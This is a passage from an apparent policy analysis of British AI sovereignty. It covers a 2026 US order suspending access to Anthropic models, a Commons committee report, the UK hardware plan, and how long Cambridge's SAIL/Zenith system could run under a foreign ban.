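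City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* gives a plausible reason for the refusal. The US government reportedly wanted Anthropic to withdraw the models altogether while officials assessed them, and an exemption for Britain would have defeated that purpose. Officials expected to lift the restrictions for all countries together, which is roughly what happened.

On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. When the controls ended, the company was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5 for partners in the US and abroad. Selected American organisations therefore had a powerful tool for finding security flaws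 before others did.

Britain might have expected better treatment because its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had helped look for weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards before the release. The government also had memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian company Cohere. In October 2025 the minister Lord Vallance told Parliament that these would help secure "resilient access" to leading models, according to Parallel Parliament. But an agreement with a company doesn't bind that company's government. Even the institute's own access may be insecure, if Kelly's later report, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, is right.

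The immediate damage was probably small. The Next Web describes hospitals, financial firms and government researchers losing a tool they had built into their work, but Fable 5 had been public for only three days. Few of them can have depended on it, and they could go back to an older model. An order against a model that hospitals had used every day for three years would be much more serious.

The next order could also last longer. In June, American customers lost access too, which gave the US government a domestic reason to settle the matter. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. Companies with such checks could obey a similar order by cutting off only foreign users.

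### The committee's report

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *Science diplomacy* (2026) on 7 July, six days after Fable 5 returned. The committee had begun its inquiry in April 2025 and concentrated on health, quantum technology and space. The export order came near the end of the inquiry, but it became the MPs' main example of the danger of relying on allies.

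They were criticising the government's view of sovereignty as leverage. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, had argued that Britain did not have to build everything alone but should become indispensable in some technologies, so that other countries would have to take its interests into account. The UK government called this being "a keystone in the global AI architecture". Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* reports that the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, replied that leverage might not be enough and that Britain risked losing access "at the whim of its partners".

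The June episode supports Onwurah, since British expertise in testing models did not win an exemption. But it is weak evidence against leverage in general, because Britain had little in June that Anthropic or the US government urgently needed. Chip design could be different because the British company Arm supplies technology for many of the most advanced AI chips, so a long dispute over hardware would harm both sides.

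The MPs asked the government to define technological sovereignty, identify the main dependencies and use the results to guide spending. Starmer had declined to publish a list of technologies that needed British investment, saying it would mean "telegraphing our specific vulnerabilities to hostile actors". According to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026), the committee replied that secrecy was unlikely to hide much from Russia or China but left British companies "in the dark". It suggested giving any sensitive details to Parliament's intelligence committee in confidence.

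The previous Conservative government had already proposed a rough method for making these choices, which was to decide whether to own each technology, collaborate on it or buy access to it. Onwurah told the Commons on 9 July that ministers applied this method at too high a level to guide decisions, according to Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee* (2026). SAIL, for example, looks like collaboration when treated as a single project, but Britain would own the machine, collaborate on some of the software and buy access to the chips. A hospital could not tell from the label "collaborate" which part might fail.

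The same committee had proposed a more direct remedy in a separate report in early June. Bennett School of Public Policy's *Bennett research referenced in House of Commons report* (2026) quotes a suggestion that the government reserve a growing share of public AI spending, outside defence, for firms that are both British-owned and based in Britain. StackHPC might qualify, but AMD and Dell would not. If the government adopted this rule, SAIL's partners would have a reason to give British companies more of the work.

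### One £1.1 billion plan

The UK government published the *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), its largest recent commitment to British AI hardware, on 8 June, two days before SAIL's announcement and four days before the export order. The plan describes "over £1.1 billion" of support, and the main items add up as follows.

| Item | £ million |
| --- | --- |
| A national AI supercomputer, due in 2030 | 750 |
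| The British Business Bank's maximum contribution to a venture fund | 150 |
| Development and testing of new AI hardware | 120 |
| Skills | 80 |
| Research on hardware security | 18 |
| Total | 1,118 |

The £750 million includes the £400 million for specialised AI chips that ministers announced in the same week. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* also mentions £750 million for a supercomputing service in Edinburgh, but that project is separate from the plan. Some of the £1.1 billion was not new. The government had already promised £100 million for new inference chips, and only £45 million of the skills money was additional.

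SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan*, written after Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer as Prime Minister in July, describes a £1.1 billion plan that followed the MPs' warning. This is almost certainly the June plan, not a second one. The total and the £750 million for a supercomputer and British chips are the same, and the government's page for the plan lists no update since 8 June. If they are the same plan, it was a response to neither the MPs nor the export order.

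The government's announcement mentions Zenith but not SAIL. The government is giving at least £20 million more to the Scaling Inference Lab, where AMD is already working with Oriole, to build "a national capability for testing and validating new AI compute systems". That work is close to SAIL's task of integrating new technologies. SAIL would have a better claim to public money if it concentrated on the stage after such tests, when a hospital or council has to put the hardware to use.

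Burnham has so far changed the structure of government more than the hardware plan. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, gained a cabinet seat, and the post of technology secretary disappeared, according to ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department*. Burnham also set up an AI taskforce under Lord Vallance, who reports directly to the Prime Minister. The UK government compares it with the taskforce that bought Covid-19 vaccines. The AI taskforce's job includes transforming public services with AI, so it could be a natural sponsor for SAIL if the lab wants to serve public bodies.

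The new government has continued to back British suppliers. On 11 November, the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) announced an investment in Fractile, a chip company in Bristol and London. On 2 December, Narayan named the first two winners of a scheme for British AI companies, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026). If Fractile's chips work, SAIL could be a good place to test whether hospital software runs on them, though AMD, which supports the lab, might be less enthusiastic about that test.

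### Who controls what at Cambridge

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) separates control of AI computing into three levels: the country where the machines are located, the nationality of the company or body that provides them, and the nationality of the company that makes the accelerators. Zenith is British on the first two levels and American on the third. An American cloud company's data centre in Britain, filled with Nvidia chips, is British only on the first.

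The difference between territory and provider is large. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) estimates that Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%. The researchers presumably count public machines with American chips as sovereign, since otherwise the second figure would be close to zero.

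Amro Awad, one of the Oxford researchers, explains that foreign cloud companies run most of these British data centres through a control plane, the software that creates accounts, starts virtual machines and controls who may use them. A company could block British customers' access to it from abroad, and they would be unable to use the servers even though the machines still had power. Zenith's users log in through Cambridge's own portal, and university staff run the system. AMD does not have to approve logins or jobs.

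These three levels leave out much of what a working AI service needs. *Refreshing the UK's strategic approach to AI*, a policy brief from ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, adds models and applications to the places where foreign control can affect Britain. The test below assumes that SAIL runs on Zenith and that the US government issues a much harsher order than June's, barring American companies from dealing with Cambridge at all.

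| Layer | Who controls it | What happens to the installed system | What happens to future supply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Site | University of Cambridge | Keeps running | No direct effect |
| Operator | Research Computing Service | Keeps running | Staff lose help from AMD and Dell engineers |
| Data | Hospitals and other data owners | Stays available | American sources could stop sending new data |
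| Software | Mostly open-source projects; AMD leads ROCm | Existing copies keep working | AMD stops giving support and firmware updates |
| Servers | Dell (US) | Work until parts fail | No new servers or spare parts |
| Network | Nvidia (US) | Works until parts fail | No new equipment or spare parts |
| Chip design | AMD (US) | Chips keep working | No new accelerators |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC (Taiwan), for AMD | Chips keep working | US rules can also cover chips made abroad |
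| AI models | The developer, or anyone with a downloaded copy | Downloaded models keep working; American hosted models stop | Cambridge may not get newer versions |

So the US government could do little to shut down the installed machine immediately, but it could block almost everything needed to repair, extend or replace it.

### How long the machine would last

An accelerator doesn't need permission from AMD each time it runs a program, so Zenith would still work after a ban, but it would slowly lose capacity as parts failed. If 5% of its estimated 576 accelerators broke each year and Cambridge could replace none of them, about 470 would be left after four years (576 × 0.95⁴), still enough for many hospital services. The 5% is an assumption, and failures in the network or cooling could stop many working chips at once. A store of spare parts in Cambridge would help, and would be a useful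 contribution to SAIL from Dell and AMD.

Security updates could be a problem sooner. Engineers in Britain could fix the open-source software themselves or use fixes from developers elsewhere. US export rules generally exclude software that anyone can already download, so a ban on dealing with Cambridge would not easily cut off its access to PyTorch or OpenStack. But AMD supplies the firmware, the low-level code that runs inside its chips, in compiled form. If someone found a serious flaw in the firmware, Cambridge might have to disconnect the machine from outside networks or stop using it for patient records.

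The date of a ban would matter as much as its terms. The hardware lasts about four years, so the university could keep using it for several years after a ban today, but a ban in 2030 would come just as the university needed a replacement. Local control of an installed machine therefore gives the university time to find another supplier, though less of it each year as the machine ages.

Blocking chip exports would also be legally easier than blocking access to models. The Next Web reports that export lawyers told Reuters the June order was legally weak because customers use the models remotely and nothing physically leaves the United States. Accelerators, however, are physical exports. The foreign direct product rule extends American controls to some goods that other countries make with American technology, so manufacturing AMD's chips in Taiwan would not put them beyond those controls. In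 a March debate on technology sovereignty, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), Onwurah warned that the US government could also put British companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, and cut them off from cloud services, software and AI tools.

Such a ban on Britain looks politically unlikely. *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026) describes a US programme to sell the whole American "AI technology stack" abroad. AMD and Dell would lose sales, and an ally's research machines would be an odd target. But the US government surprised the AI industry in June, so neither Cambridge nor a hospital should treat the risk as zero.

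### Patient data under US law

An outside government might want to read data as well as block a service. The US Cloud Act lets American authorities compel companies under US jurisdiction to hand over data they hold abroad. Onwurah raised this in the March debate, and Computer Weekly has reported criticism that the former technology department neglected the Act's implications.

SAIL could be safer in this respect than an American cloud service, because the University of Cambridge would hold the data. It would lose some of that advantage if American companies had copies, and support work can create copies that are easy to overlook. When a program crashes, for example, an operator may send the manufacturer a diagnostic file containing fragments of memory, which on a medical system could include a patient's record. Cambridge's own staff could remove such material first, or ask AMD's engineers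 to reproduce the fault with invented records.

Foreign control can also affect data that isn't secret. IceNet, a sea-ice model, lost its American satellite data in 2025 even though it ran on a British machine. For projects like this, SAIL could keep local copies of the data and test a second source before the first one stops.

### What SAIL could have done in June

Even if SAIL had been open and had the whole of Zenith, it could not have restored Fable 5, because Anthropic doesn't release the parameters needed to run the model. Controlling computing does not give Britain control of the leading models, although ministers often discuss the two together. On 8 July the technology secretary told the Commons committee that she wanted sovereign capability in leading models, chips and computing. SAIL would mainly help with computing.

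A model that Cambridge had already downloaded would have kept working. Kimi K2.7, a freely available Chinese model, was one of those that found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests. Axios reported in June that Chinese companies were releasing models that rivalled Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. These models can be large, but one with a trillion parameters, stored at an average of 4.25 bits per parameter, takes up about 530 gigabytes, less than a quarter of the accelerator memory in one Zenith node.

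The developers of a downloaded model can't withdraw the copy in Cambridge, but Cambridge still depends on them for new versions. If they stop publishing them, the copy will fall behind. A British team could slow this by continuing to adapt the copy to British tasks.

A hospital also needs more than a spare model on disk, since the spare may misread instructions written for the usual one or format its answers differently. SAIL could prepare for this with drills. One day each quarter, a hospital could move a low-risk service, such as summarising old letters for an audit, from its commercial supplier to a model at Cambridge. Staff would record how long the switch took and which answers got worse. Zenith could not replace Fable 5 for the whole country, but it might keep a few important services going.

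### Whether the label fits

Several definitions of sovereignty were in use by the summer of 2026, and SAIL would meet some of them. Pinsent Masons' *Tech sovereignty* defines the term as infrastructure that one jurisdiction entirely operates, houses and governs. Zenith meets this definition because it doesn't cover who made the chips. In the March debate, the MP Martin Wrigley proposed a simpler test, that a foreign power could not switch the technology off. Zenith passes this test today but could fail it later if it needed parts. A House of Commons briefing used a much looser definition, based on an organisation's ability to make informed choices about its digital future. Onwurah objected that choosing between Amazon and Microsoft would then count as sovereignty.

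The argument for calling SAIL sovereign is that it runs locally and uses open software. The June order worked so quickly because Anthropic controlled every running copy of Fable 5. The order had no effect on models that people had already downloaded. Hazell concluded that if Britain rents its AI from abroad, "someone else holds the off switch". The university would hold that switch at Cambridge, so a council that ran its own model there could reasonably expect the service to survive an order like the one in June.

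A second chip supplier is a weaker part of this case. As an invented example, suppose there is a 10% chance that any one maker fails to deliver when Britain needs chips, because of a shortage or a cancelled product, and a separate 2% chance that the US government stops all American makers. With one supplier, the chance of getting no chips is 1 − 0.98 × 0.9, or about 12%. With two, it falls to 1 − 0.98 × 0.99, or about 3%. This is why AMD is a useful alternative to Nvidia, but in this example two-thirds of the remaining risk comes from the US government, and a third American supplier would not reduce that risk. Only a supplier outside American control could, and even a British chip might depend on American design software or factories in Taiwan.

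Critics of the label can point to the same list of companies. AMD, Dell, Nvidia and the developers of the leading Western models all answer to the government that issued the June order. Britain got no exemption despite its close alliance with the United States, and the first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 were American. A hospital board that sees "sovereign" on a contract may think somebody has dealt with this risk. The critics are right about future supply and about models like Fable 5. They have a harder time explaining why it matters so much who runs the data centre, which accounts for the difference between Oxford's 4% and 0.1%.

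The third view is that sovereignty comes in degrees. Kerry and colleagues argue that no country, including the United States and China, can develop AI entirely alone. American companies need Taiwanese factories, and those factories need Dutch machines to print the circuits. The British government accepted this in its hardware plan, writing, "We will not seek to replicate every part of global supply chains". This view best explains why an installed machine can be fairly secure while its replacement is not. Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting drew a similar distinction, telling SC Media UK that a business with local infrastructure and downloadable models may have operational sovereignty without strategic sovereignty, which is a fair description of what SAIL could offer.

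The weakness of this view is that almost any project can claim some degree of sovereignty, which is why the MPs wanted a definition. SAIL's partners could give the word a meaning users can check by publishing, for each service, who can switch it off, which American companies hold any of its data, which model would replace the usual one, and how many months it could run without deliveries from abroad. A hospital could then decide whether that was long enough to arrange an alternative.
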